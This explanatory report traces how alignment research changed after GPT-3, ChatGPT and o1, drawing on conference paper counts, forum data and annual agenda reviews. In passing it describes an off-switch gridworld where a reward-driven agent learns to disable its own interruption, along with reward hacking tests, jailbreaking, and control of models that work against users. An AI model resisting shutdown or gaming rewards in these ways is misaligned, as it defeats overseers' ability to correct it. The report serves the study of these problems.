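# New frontier model releases and shifts in alignment research

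## What were the three releases, and what does alignment research consist of?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers have several times changed what they work on after a company released a new AI system, most visibly after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024. All three were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day.

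These changes raise a question about how the field makes up its mind. When a new model appears and researchers drop one research agenda (a stated problem, with a method and a reason to think the method will help) for another, have they learned something, or have they followed the crowd's attention? A new system can be good evidence about what later and more dangerous systems will be like. It can also be merely salient, which is to say hard to stop thinking about, however little it tells anyone. More work now hangs on the answer than in 2019, when safety papers made up 0.3 percent of accepted papers at three large machine-learning conferences; by 2026 the share was 8.3 percent, according to the count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

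### The three releases

GPT-3 was a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text and that people can then prompt, or train further, to do tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented it in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), ten times more than any earlier ordinary, non-sparse model. A user could now show the model a task inside the prompt by typing a description and some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and GPT-3 would carry on with the next case without retraining. On one trivia test it answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2 percent with examples, which matched the best systems trained specially for the task. Few people could try GPT-3 at first. OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta on 11 June, by application, and its separate programme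 for academics began with "a very limited number of researchers" and drew tens of thousands of applicants. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly.

ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, was technically a smaller step. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions, and trained it with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year. The novelty was that people could hold a conversation with it on a web page for free. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days.

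OpenAI changed the training itself with o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024. o1 was a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good results) to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, against 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o, and that its score rose with the computing time it spent on each answer. The version that customers got that day, o1-preview, solved 44.6 percent. OpenAI (2024) gave it to paying ChatGPT subscribers, at first with a limit of 30 messages a week, and to developers in a high usage tier. Users saw a model-generated summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text.

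GPT-3 showed a striking new ability in 2020, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could examine it. ChatGPT made the technology available to everybody in 2022, though it revealed little that a close reader of the InstructGPT work did not already know. o1 gave researchers a new thing to study, its chain of thought, but OpenAI hid most of it. If researchers reacted only to technical information, ChatGPT should have moved them least, unless the public's reaction was also worth learning from.

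### The main kinds of alignment research

Alignment research is hard to sort into categories, as Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noted in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which drew on about 500 articles. Five overlapping kinds matter most for this report.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of goal-directed agents, independent of any particular AI design. The best-known organisation working on it is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. One standard problem concerns the off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a compact version, in which an agent maximises its expected total reward and being off is worth 0. The agent does better to block the switch if it expects more than 0 from carrying on, and to switch itself off if it expects less. It is indifferent only if it expects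 exactly 0. The problem is to define a goal under which the agent neither resists shutdown nor seeks it, and a mathematician can work on that with pen and paper. Another strand, embedded agency, addresses a gap in textbook theory, which places the agent outside its environment. A real machine is part of the world it has to model, so it can never hold a complete model of that world.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. OpenAI then had the model generate several replies to the same message, and trainers ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to score replies as the trainers would, and OpenAI used those scores as the reward when training the chatbot further.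 Because the method trains a model to produce what raters prefer, the model can also pick up their quirks. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough.

RLHF works poorly where people cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. In one proposal, debate, two copies of an AI argue over a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the side that wins. For example, the question might be whether a very long computer program has a security hole. The judge cannot read the whole program, but if one side wrongly claims it is secure, the other can point to the faulty line, which the judge can check. The proposal rests on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*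 already reported that theorists had constructed questions on which debate, in simplified mathematical models, misses the right answer, and that nobody knew how it would perform on ambiguous questions.

All of these methods work on the model from the outside. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. A researcher might record that activity while a model answers honestly and while it follows instructions to lie, then train the probe to tell the two apart. The researcher can then run the probe on answers whose honesty is in doubt. Another tool is steering, in which researchers alter the internal activity and watch how the model's behaviour changes. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists detecting hidden goals as a use of both probes and steering.

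Red-teaming means searching for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly. The term was used fairly loosely in the GPT-3 period. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, applies it to continually questioning a model for bias, misuse and safety problems. Jailbreaking is a narrower example, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules. OpenAI reported that on one of its hardest jailbreaking tests, GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 and o1-preview scored 84. A higher score means the model kept to its rules more often.

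### What researchers expected before 2020

Most of this vocabulary is older than GPT-3, but many of the people who used it were picturing an agent that learns by reinforcement in a game or a simulated world. When Shah listed notable AI progress for his review, he gave six results from games and robotics, including programs for StarCraft, Dota and poker and a robot that could sometimes solve a Rubik's cube. He gave language models one line, though he called them "eerily good at capturing language". He chose the results because they interested him, so the list is better evidence of what a well-read alignment researcher noticed than of what AI could do. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, a talk based largely on the same review, he described his own research as deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve humans.

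At DeepMind, the few people who took human-level AI seriously mostly thought it would need a body, even if only a virtual one. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined in 2018, describes a team that trained avatars in simulations. The team also spent a while building Gaia, a huge game world where agents would hunt and eat each other, repeating parts of evolution. The essay is a polemic against AI companies' safety work, written from memory years later, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it on this point.

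The same picture shaped practical safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. A year later, Leike and colleagues built a set of small game worlds to test such problems, including the off switch. In that game, an agent crosses a grid of at most ten squares by ten to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing a point at every step. The direct route leads through a square that, half the time, holds the agent there until the game ends at step 100. A longer route passes over a button that disables this interruption. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the longer one 20, the direct route brings 40 points half the time and minus 100 the other half, an average of minus 30, while the longer route always brings 30. An agent that learns from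 points alone will therefore learn to disable its own off switch. Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on their grids, and both became good at collecting points. Where the points left out part of what the designers wanted, however, both did poorly on a hidden score that included safety.

Leike and colleagues left interpretability and scalable oversight out of the set because these topics were harder to turn into grids, not because they thought them unimportant. The available test bed was therefore shaping the choice of problems well before GPT-3. The grids have also outlasted that generation of agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of them, with prompts that contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves.

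Paul Christiano was in a minority when he argued in 2016 for what people now call prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent, and thought that was enough because researchers could start at once and much of what they learned would probably carry over to other kinds of AI. As *What just happened?* recounts, he was arguing against people who thought useful work had to wait until they knew what powerful AI would look like, and against people who thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, a view common at MIRI. *What just happened?* is critical of much that grew out of Christiano's idea but grants that events have borne out his forecast. Prosaic AI did not yet mean language models. Christiano expected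 reinforcement learning to produce such a system, and his worked example was an automated company that maximised its profit.

After GPT-3's release, a forum reader who did not follow alignment research in depth asked about it in *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?* The reader described a "striking disconnect" between researchers' writing about goals, utility functions and deception and a program that predicted text. One commenter replied that prosaic safety research dealt with systems like GPT-3, and that the more abstract work still applied because it was meant to prepare for far more capable AI. Another was less sure, and wondered whether it might be a mistake to talk about GPT-3's goals, as it would be to talk about a graphing calculator's.

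### Beliefs, projects, people and money

A release can change what researchers believe, what individual researchers work on, who and how many people are in the field, and where money goes. These don't necessarily change together.

GPT-3 changed beliefs quickly. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that its gains from sheer size came "to the surprise of most (including myself)", and *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021) describes a workshop whose participants were also surprised. But a researcher outside OpenAI who changed their mind in June 2020 could not simply switch to experiments on GPT-3, because OpenAI kept its waiting list for another 17 months and its academic programme prioritised work on fairness and representation.

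Researchers can also change their beliefs before any release prompts them to. According to a recollection in *What just happened?*, Jan Leike, first author of the gridworlds paper, told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that human-level AI might be about six years away because existing methods would keep improving with more computing power. Leike was working that year with the piece's author on avatars that followed spoken-style instructions in game-like environments, so his short forecast had not yet led him to large language models. Conversely, a doctoral student may take up language models because they are cheap to use and easy to publish on, while still thinking that the danger lies in some other kind of system.

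Newcomers can also change the field's average project without anyone changing their mind. DeepMind's safety team had trouble recruiting around 2018 and mainly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background, according to the same essay. Engineers who join later with experience training language models will tend to do alignment research on those models. If the earlier researchers keep working on the same topics at the same rate, those topics will make up a smaller share of the field.

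Money is the easiest of the four to misread, because the many billions of dollars that ChatGPT drew into AI were invested in AI companies and their products. We can infer very little from that investment about grants for, say, agent foundations or interpretability research at a university. Some of the money did pay for safety teams inside the companies, where researchers had access to the newest models and an employer with products to improve. A count of published papers doesn't distinguish between these causes, because a paper on language models is counted the same way whether its author had a change of mind, a new job or a new grant.

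## How much did published alignment research change between 2019 and 2026?

Safety research grew very fast at the big machine-learning conferences, mostly after 2023. Two projects measured this growth in 2026 by having language models read the abstracts of accepted papers. Their totals agree closely, but their accounts of what safety researchers worked on before ChatGPT differ, mainly because they defined the field differently. Both counted AI safety research, which is somewhat broader than alignment because it also includes, for example, work on stopping people from misusing a model that behaves as its developers intended.

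### The yearly totals

The 8.3 percent figure for 2026 comes from the AI Safety Research Tracker, which released its results in July 2026. The project covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify each paper as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

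| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Share divided by previous year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1.5 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.4 |

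The last column is calculated from unrounded shares. The one large jump is from 2023 to 2024, when the safety share rose to 2.7 times its 2023 level. The conferences also grew by about a third that year, but this explains little of the increase in the number of safety papers. At the 2023 share, the 2024 conferences would have accepted about 136 safety papers, but they accepted 370.

The share also doubled from 2019 to 2020, but the number of safety papers was tiny. If the classifier had found nine more safety papers in 2019, almost the whole increase would disappear.

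Ratios understate the later growth. The share rose by 0.6 percentage points in 2023, 2.6 in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. So 2024 looks more like the start of a steady climb than a one-off surge. If a burst of excitement had brought in a single group of authors whose output then held steady, the share would have levelled off in 2025.

### Lining the totals up with the releases

Conference papers lag behind events. ICLR closes submissions in late September or early October of the year before, ICML in late January or early February, and NeurIPS usually in May. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the ICLR 2023 deadline had passed and the ICML 2023 deadline was about eight weeks away. The 2024 conferences were the first for which every author had at least ten months after the release to plan, run and write up a project. If ChatGPT drew people into safety research, their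 papers should have started appearing in large numbers in 2024, and they did. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta released Llama 2, with downloadable weights, that July, so the timing is consistent with an effect from ChatGPT but doesn't separate it from the effects of these later models.

There is no comparable jump after GPT-3. OpenAI presented it in late May 2020, about a week before the NeurIPS deadline, which was too late to have caused that year's increase. The share fell slightly in 2021, the first conference year that GPT-3 could have affected from start to finish. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI still had a waiting list for access at the ICLR 2022 deadline. Some of the growth in 2022 and 2023 may be a delayed effect of GPT-3, but an increase from 31 papers to 48 is too small to tell.

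The reasoning models are a different case, because by then there were plenty of safety papers to count. OpenAI announced o1 less than three weeks before the ICLR 2025 deadline, which makes 2026 the first full conference year for reasoning models. The share rose by a factor of 1.4 that year, in line with a climb that was already under way. One likely reason is that a total can't register a change of subject. A researcher who published on RLHF in 2024 and on chains of thought in 2026 adds one safety paper each time. In 2022 there were few safety researchers at these conferences who could have switched to chatbots, so a reaction to ChatGPT had to show up mostly as new safety papers by people from outside. By late 2024 there were hundreds who could turn to reasoning models without changing the total at all. (The 2026 figure also lacks NeurIPS, the conference with the latest deadline.)

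### A second count

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted safety papers to test their argument that the field ignores harm to Black people. They covered 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the three in the Tracker, a fourth general AI conference (AAAI), three on language processing and three on ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages. One language model screened every title and abstract, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model then read those again and classified safety as a side note, one of two equal aims or the main aim. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

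| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The row for 2021 and 2022 is the total minus the other years. The jump comes at the same point as in the Tracker and is almost the same size, from 1.5 to 4.0 percent here and from 1.5 to 4.2 percent in the Tracker. This agreement is reassuring, but the two counts are not fully independent, because about 59 percent of the papers Silva and Oduro counted come from the Tracker's three conferences, and both projects used DeepSeek models.

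Silva and Oduro did more to check their labels. They had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on a sample. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.83 for a paper's broad subject, but only 0.46 for whether safety was more than a side note. The models agreed on 85 percent of papers on that last question, but most papers pass that test, so two careless judges would often agree too. One of the two researchers then reviewed all 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. Because only one person judged them, it is unclear how often another would have agreed. The procedure also can't catch papers that both models got wrong in the same way.

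The weak label affects the growth rate much more than the shape of the curve. Silva and Oduro report that the looser count, before they dropped the side notes, runs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the stricter one in every year, and they conclude that the trend doesn't depend on the filter. But adding 1.5 to 2 points to both ends turns a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 percent into one from at least 2 percent to about 8, which is roughly a fourfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. The large multiples in both datasets depend heavily on how strictly safety was defined in years when there was hardly any safety research. The increase in percentage points is less sensitive to that definition.

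In Silva and Oduro's data, papers on AI ethics, such as work on discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers throughout the period. A general rise in concern about AI's effects on people should have increased that share too. The growth was therefore specific to safety, or at least to papers the two projects classified as safety.

### Shares and numbers of papers

The mix of subjects changed as well. According to Silva and Oduro, more than half of safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, and over a sixth were about agent foundations. By 2025 most were about attacking, restraining or testing language models. The paper counts below are Silva and Oduro's percentages multiplied by the yearly totals.

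| Subject group | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | about 417 |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |

The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences stayed about the same, going from 6 of 34 (17.6 percent) to about 8 of 1,282 (0.6 percent). The topic's share fell because other topics grew. The percentages alone could suggest that researchers had abandoned agent foundations, and Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but this is true only of its share.

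A topic's share of safety papers changes by the topic's growth factor divided by the field's. Agent foundations grew by a factor of 8/6, or about 1.3, while safety papers as a whole grew by a factor of 1,282/34, or about 38. The share of agent foundations therefore had to fall to about one twenty-eighth of what it was, even if every researcher who worked on it in 2020 carried on as before. Interpretability's share fell by more than 20 percentage points for the same reason, although the number of papers on it rose about 22-fold.

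The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If agent foundations had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 17 papers in 2025 instead of 8. The subject kept its old output but attracted few of the newcomers. The totals don't show whether its researchers never changed their minds or whether some left and others took their place.

These shares are based on very few papers. There were only 34 in 2020, so moving one paper from one subject to another changes a share by 3 percentage points. The standard 95 percent interval for that year is about 39 to 71 percent for interpretability and about 8 to 34 percent for agent foundations. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers. The rise of attacks, defences and testing is too large to be explained by the small number of papers, but the exact size of the fall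 in any other subject is unreliable.

### What counts as safety

The Tracker's data differ from Silva and Oduro's for the early years. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability was already far ahead in 2020 and then lost share.

Adversarial robustness is the study of inputs designed to fool a model. For years the standard example was a photograph with a few pixels changed, too subtly for a person to notice, that made an image classifier misidentify the object. Silva and Oduro count such work as safety only when the target is a language model or an agent. If the target is a specialised vision model, they class the paper as reliability, which they keep separate from safety. Their rule for interpretability is looser, since any paper with general insight into how models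 work counts as safety, even if it studies a toy network. Most robustness papers in 2020 were about images, so these rules exclude much of that work and leave interpretability as the largest topic. The Tracker evidently includes more robustness work, with 298 papers from three conferences over eight years, compared with Silva and Oduro's 127 from ten conferences over six years.

Neither rule is wrong. Silva and Oduro wanted a definition close to the one that AI companies use in their safety policies, but their rule makes it harder to measure a reaction to new models. A researcher who spent 2020 finding inputs that fool image classifiers and 2024 finding prompts that fool chatbots counts as a new entrant to AI safety, even though the methods and motives may be much the same. Some of the growth in 2024 must come from such researchers. It reflects a move towards language models, but not necessarily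 any new concern about where AI is heading.

The number of papers counted as safety research can depend heavily on the definition used. Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who treated robustness and explainability as part of safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 percent as safety, almost a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning. The two projects agreed on ethics papers 81 percent of the time.

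The conference data don't show whether interpretability became more or less prominent between 2020 and 2025. They do show that work on language models' behaviour (red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards) grew from very little to most of the field, and that some subjects had almost no papers at first. The Tracker found 55 papers testing for dangerous capabilities and 34 on scheming and deception, nearly all of them recent.

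### Forum posts and preprints

Conferences were never the main outlet for the older kinds of alignment research. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers publish informally, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. The data end in spring 2022, during the GPT-3 period. Output on the two platforms grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 a year, partly because the Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and gave researchers a new place to publish.

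To find out what the articles were about, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. A standard algorithm then sorted the lists into five groups. The researchers looked at who had written the most in each group and then named it.

| Group | Articles |
|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (mostly agent foundations) | 988 |
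| Value alignment (working out what people want) | 670 |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 |
| Agent alignment (systems that act, usually trained by reinforcement learning) | 567 |
| AI governance | 383 |

These sizes add up to 3,201, somewhat more than the forum posts and arXiv papers combined, so they are approximate. Foundations was the largest group, with 31 percent of the articles, whereas Silva and Oduro found six papers on agent foundations at ten conferences in 2020. Conference proceedings are therefore a poor guide to what happened to the subject, because its researchers seldom published there.

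The foundations group also depended on very few people. According to Kirchner and colleagues, its five most prolific authors had 444 articles between them, counting joint ones more than once, compared with 75 for the five most prolific authors on tool alignment. When so few people write so much of the research, one of them changing jobs can look like a change of direction in the whole field.

In their data, the number of arXiv papers on alignment fell sharply after 2019, just before GPT-3 appeared, while forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on everything in arXiv's main AI section. It picked out 4,621 articles. Counted this way, alignment papers increased after 2019 as steeply as forum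 posts. Without this check, the drop could have been mistaken for an effect of GPT-3's release.

The correction is rough because the program often misjudged papers and added so many of them. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, it scored the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, and it enlarged the arXiv collection more than sixfold. The original fall was probably an artefact, but the true rate of growth remains uncertain.

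### Agendas that appeared, grew or vanished

For the years after ChatGPT, an annual list of active research agendas covers blog posts and one-person projects as well as papers. A small group has published it since 2023 and calls it a shallow review because members spend only an hour or two on each entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) followed a first edition in 2023, and Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the third in 2025. The first two roughly estimate how many people worked full-time on an agenda. The third more often gives the number of papers and posts, so the last column below isn't comparable with the others.

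| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models' capabilities | about 63 people | more than 100 people | 34 outputs |
| Control (safe use of a model that may be working against its users) | about 10 people | 9 people | 22 outputs |
| Sparse autoencoders (a way of splitting a network's activity into readable parts) | no entry of its own | 10 to 50 people | 44 outputs |
| Reading or preserving a model's chain of thought | one entry, no estimate | 1 person | 17 outputs |
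| Emergent misalignment (narrow bad training that spoils behaviour in general) | none | none | 17 outputs |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 2 people | 3 people | 6 outputs |
| Cyborgism (researchers working closely with language models) | about 6 people | entry, no estimate | no entry |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | about 30 people | entry under a new name | no named successor |

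Testing grew most visibly. In 2023 it was one part of a section on understanding models. By 2025 it had its own section with 12 entries and 183 outputs, of which 57 were attempts to make models misbehave. Emergent misalignment is the clearest example of an entirely new agenda appearing within a year. Chain-of-thought monitoring is older. The 2023 list, from the year before o1, already had an entry for training models to reason in readable English and checking the reasoning for danger. Reasoning models then turned this minor idea into a busy area of research.

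Several small theoretical projects disappeared from the lists, including attempts to define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings and to have an AI work out its own goal from a mathematical specification. Theory as a whole remained, and the theory section for 2025 has nine entries and 65 outputs, with 10 of those outputs under agent foundations. The biggest loss was MIRI, once the home of agent foundations, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* mentions only as an organisation that now works on governance.

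OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to build an AI that could do alignment research, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team, and its leaders left. A list of research agendas doesn't distinguish between an agenda that ended this way and one that ended because the idea failed.

These lists are even less reliable than the paper counts. The third has about 800 links, compared with roughly 300 and 200 in the earlier ones. Arb Research attributes the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search, and estimates that the field actually grew by around 20 percent a year. That is far slower than the growth at conferences, where the number of safety papers in the Tracker doubled between 2024 and 2025. The categories also change between editions. The estimated number of people who adjust models' behaviour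 by training on their outputs was about 1,000 in 2023 and over 500 in 2025. The drop is much more likely to come from a different guess than from half of them quitting.

An absence can also be an oversight. Steve Byrnes, who works alone on how the brain produces social instincts, was on the 2023 list but missing from the first version of the 2024 one. Byrnes was still working, and the compilers restored the entry after a comment from Byrnes. For the 2024 edition, the compilers had also concentrated on the 100 forum posts that ranked highest on readers' votes and novelty. This is a sensible way to save time, but it favours whatever the community was already paying attention to.

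### Cause, quality and unpublished work

The yearly series has only one sharp change, the jump in 2024, so we can't use it to separate the possible causes. The papers were also classified by their abstracts, and once alignment had become famous, researchers had more reason to describe existing work as alignment. That would raise the count without any change in the research.

The Tracker also can't measure the quality of the research. Its compilers wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but left the scores out because language models did the task poorly and human judges were sometimes contradictory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warns that "activity is not the same as progress". A field that publishes 57 attacks on current models in a year might be learning a lot about AI or repeatedly learning the same thing.

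The largest gap is the work that companies don't publish. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, mostly at the big AI companies, yet the two entries on this work in its 2025 list contain 18 outputs. The learning-theoretic agenda, with perhaps three people, has six. Output counts therefore exaggerate the importance of groups that publish freely. They also make changes appear later than they happened. OpenAI's staff had its models before the public did, so if they changed their research plans in response, they did so before the release, and the change may never have shown up in conference papers.

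## What did GPT-3 change in 2020 and 2021?

Alignment researchers began debating GPT-3 within weeks of its release, but few of them seem to have changed projects in its first year. The larger change came in 2021, when researchers at several companies and a major funder adopted language models as a testing ground for ideas that mostly predated GPT-3.

### The first reactions

The paper that introduced GPT-3 impressed few people. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that it appeared on 28 May 2020 to "much scoffing" about the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, for moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed in July, after people in the private beta began posting demonstrations. In one, a developer described a web page in plain English and GPT-3 wrote its layout code. The demonstrations showed how GPT-3 handled requests that nobody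 at OpenAI had planned for, which the paper's scores couldn't show. However, they were a skewed sample, because people mostly post what works.

Some researchers now expected powerful AI sooner. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defining it as a system that matches people at almost all economically valuable work. In 2015 Irpan had put the chance of AGI at 10 percent by 2045, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. In August 2020 he moved the 10 percent date to 2035 and the 50 percent date to 2045, and kept the 90 percent date at 2070. GPT-3 was better than he had expected and prompted him to write the post, but he had changed his forecast before people started playing with it. His reasons for the change included better research tools, progress in learning from unlabelled data, and a larger role for computing power,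 which he now credited with 65 percent of progress instead of 50.

A commenter on *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, who already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at about 20 percent, described a surge of alarm and then took most of it back. The commenter reasoned that GPT-3 was roughly what they would have expected after GPT-2, so if it now made AGI seem closer, they had misjudged GPT-2 the year before. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't change his mind either, but he claimed the code-writing demonstrations as a victory for his side of a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson.

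Andy Jones dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. In July 2020 he argued in *Are we in an AI overhang* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later no company had announced anything close to that, and Jones called the post "shrill". He had also assumed that his own reaction was typical, but he knew of nobody else who had made the same change, even in circles where he would have expected it. One person's acquaintances are a small sample, but this is the most direct testimony there is about careers in that first year, and it counts against a rush of people into the field.

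### Wentworth on prompts

In July 2020 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that alignment would come to limit how useful GPT-3 and its successors could be. He started from the observation that GPT-3 could add small numbers, but did so more reliably if the user first typed several solved sums. The model already had the ability, and the user's problem was getting the model to use it. Wentworth thought this was a typical alignment problem, because the hard part was turning what a person wants into something the system will act on.

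He then separated alignment from capability. GPT-3's training made it continue text as a human writer would. Aligning such a system means finding a prompt that a human writer would probably have followed with what the user wants. Its capability is how well it predicts human writing. GPT-3 failed at long addition whatever the prompt, and a better predictor would succeed, so that was a failure of capability. But a perfect predictor asked for the design of a cheap fusion generator may well write what a crank or science-fiction writer would, even if it has the knowledge to do better, because such people wrote most of the documents that claim to contain one.

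Wentworth granted that capability was still a tighter limit than alignment in 2020. He expected this to change because developers knew how to improve capability, by making models larger, but had no comparable recipe for alignment. GPT-3 was also just useful enough that people could make money from better ways of directing it. He therefore predicted commercial demand for alignment, but expected the money to go mainly to improvised tricks at first.

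One commenter objected that the argument for worrying about AI had quietly changed. Writers at MIRI and elsewhere had once stressed that human values were too complex for a machine to pick up by itself. Now the problem seemed to be that a text predictor needed examples before it would do sums, which OpenAI could probably fix with a few months of work on its interface. Wentworth replied that a model might well learn a great deal about human values while learning to predict people, but somebody would still have to locate that knowledge and make the system act on it, which training for better predictions doesn't do.

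The commenter was largely right about the interface. OpenAI took about 18 months to release InstructGPT, which let users make a request directly instead of disguising it as the opening of a document. Wentworth was right that there would be a market for this. InstructGPT doesn't settle their disagreement about human values.

### Gao on scaling

By 2021 some people outside the big companies were training their own language models. Leo Gao belonged to EleutherAI, a volunteer group that organised on the chat service Discord and was trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In an essay that year, Gao explained why a language model might become the first AI to transform the world, and what alignment researchers should do in that case.

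The argument is that better text prediction should require some internal model of the world if the training data is varied enough. A model trained only on encyclopedia articles might need only patterns among words. If developers add tweets, novels, scientific data and texts in many languages, it becomes more efficient for the model to represent the people and things that all these texts are about than to memorise each kind of text separately.

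Gao then turned to scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, changes with its size, data and computing power. In OpenAI's measurements from 2020, loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent. This held over several orders of magnitude. The law has to fail eventually, because it implies that loss would approach zero, and nobody can predict human writing without error.

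It could fail in two ways. Loss might level off early, leaving models fluent but poor at reasoning, or it might keep falling until only the unpredictable part of language was left. Gao thought the second case was more dangerous because of the order in which models learn. Grammar and common facts lower the loss far more than sound logic does, so a model learns them first. Reasoning might improve slowly over many increases in size, then quickly once the easier gains ran out, with little sign of it in the loss beforehand.

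The essay was new in treating large language models as the expected form of powerful AI, but most of its proposed remedies were already familiar in 2018. They included debate, a related scheme for using AI to strengthen human judgement, and AI that only answers questions. Gao also wanted to find a model's internal representation of human values and use it as a training signal, and gave this around a 10 percent chance of working.

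### Cotra's case for practising on current models

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed case for doing alignment research directly on models like GPT-3. She was expressing her own views, not the foundation's, and said the idea wasn't original to her, since people at OpenAI and DeepMind had been thinking along similar lines.

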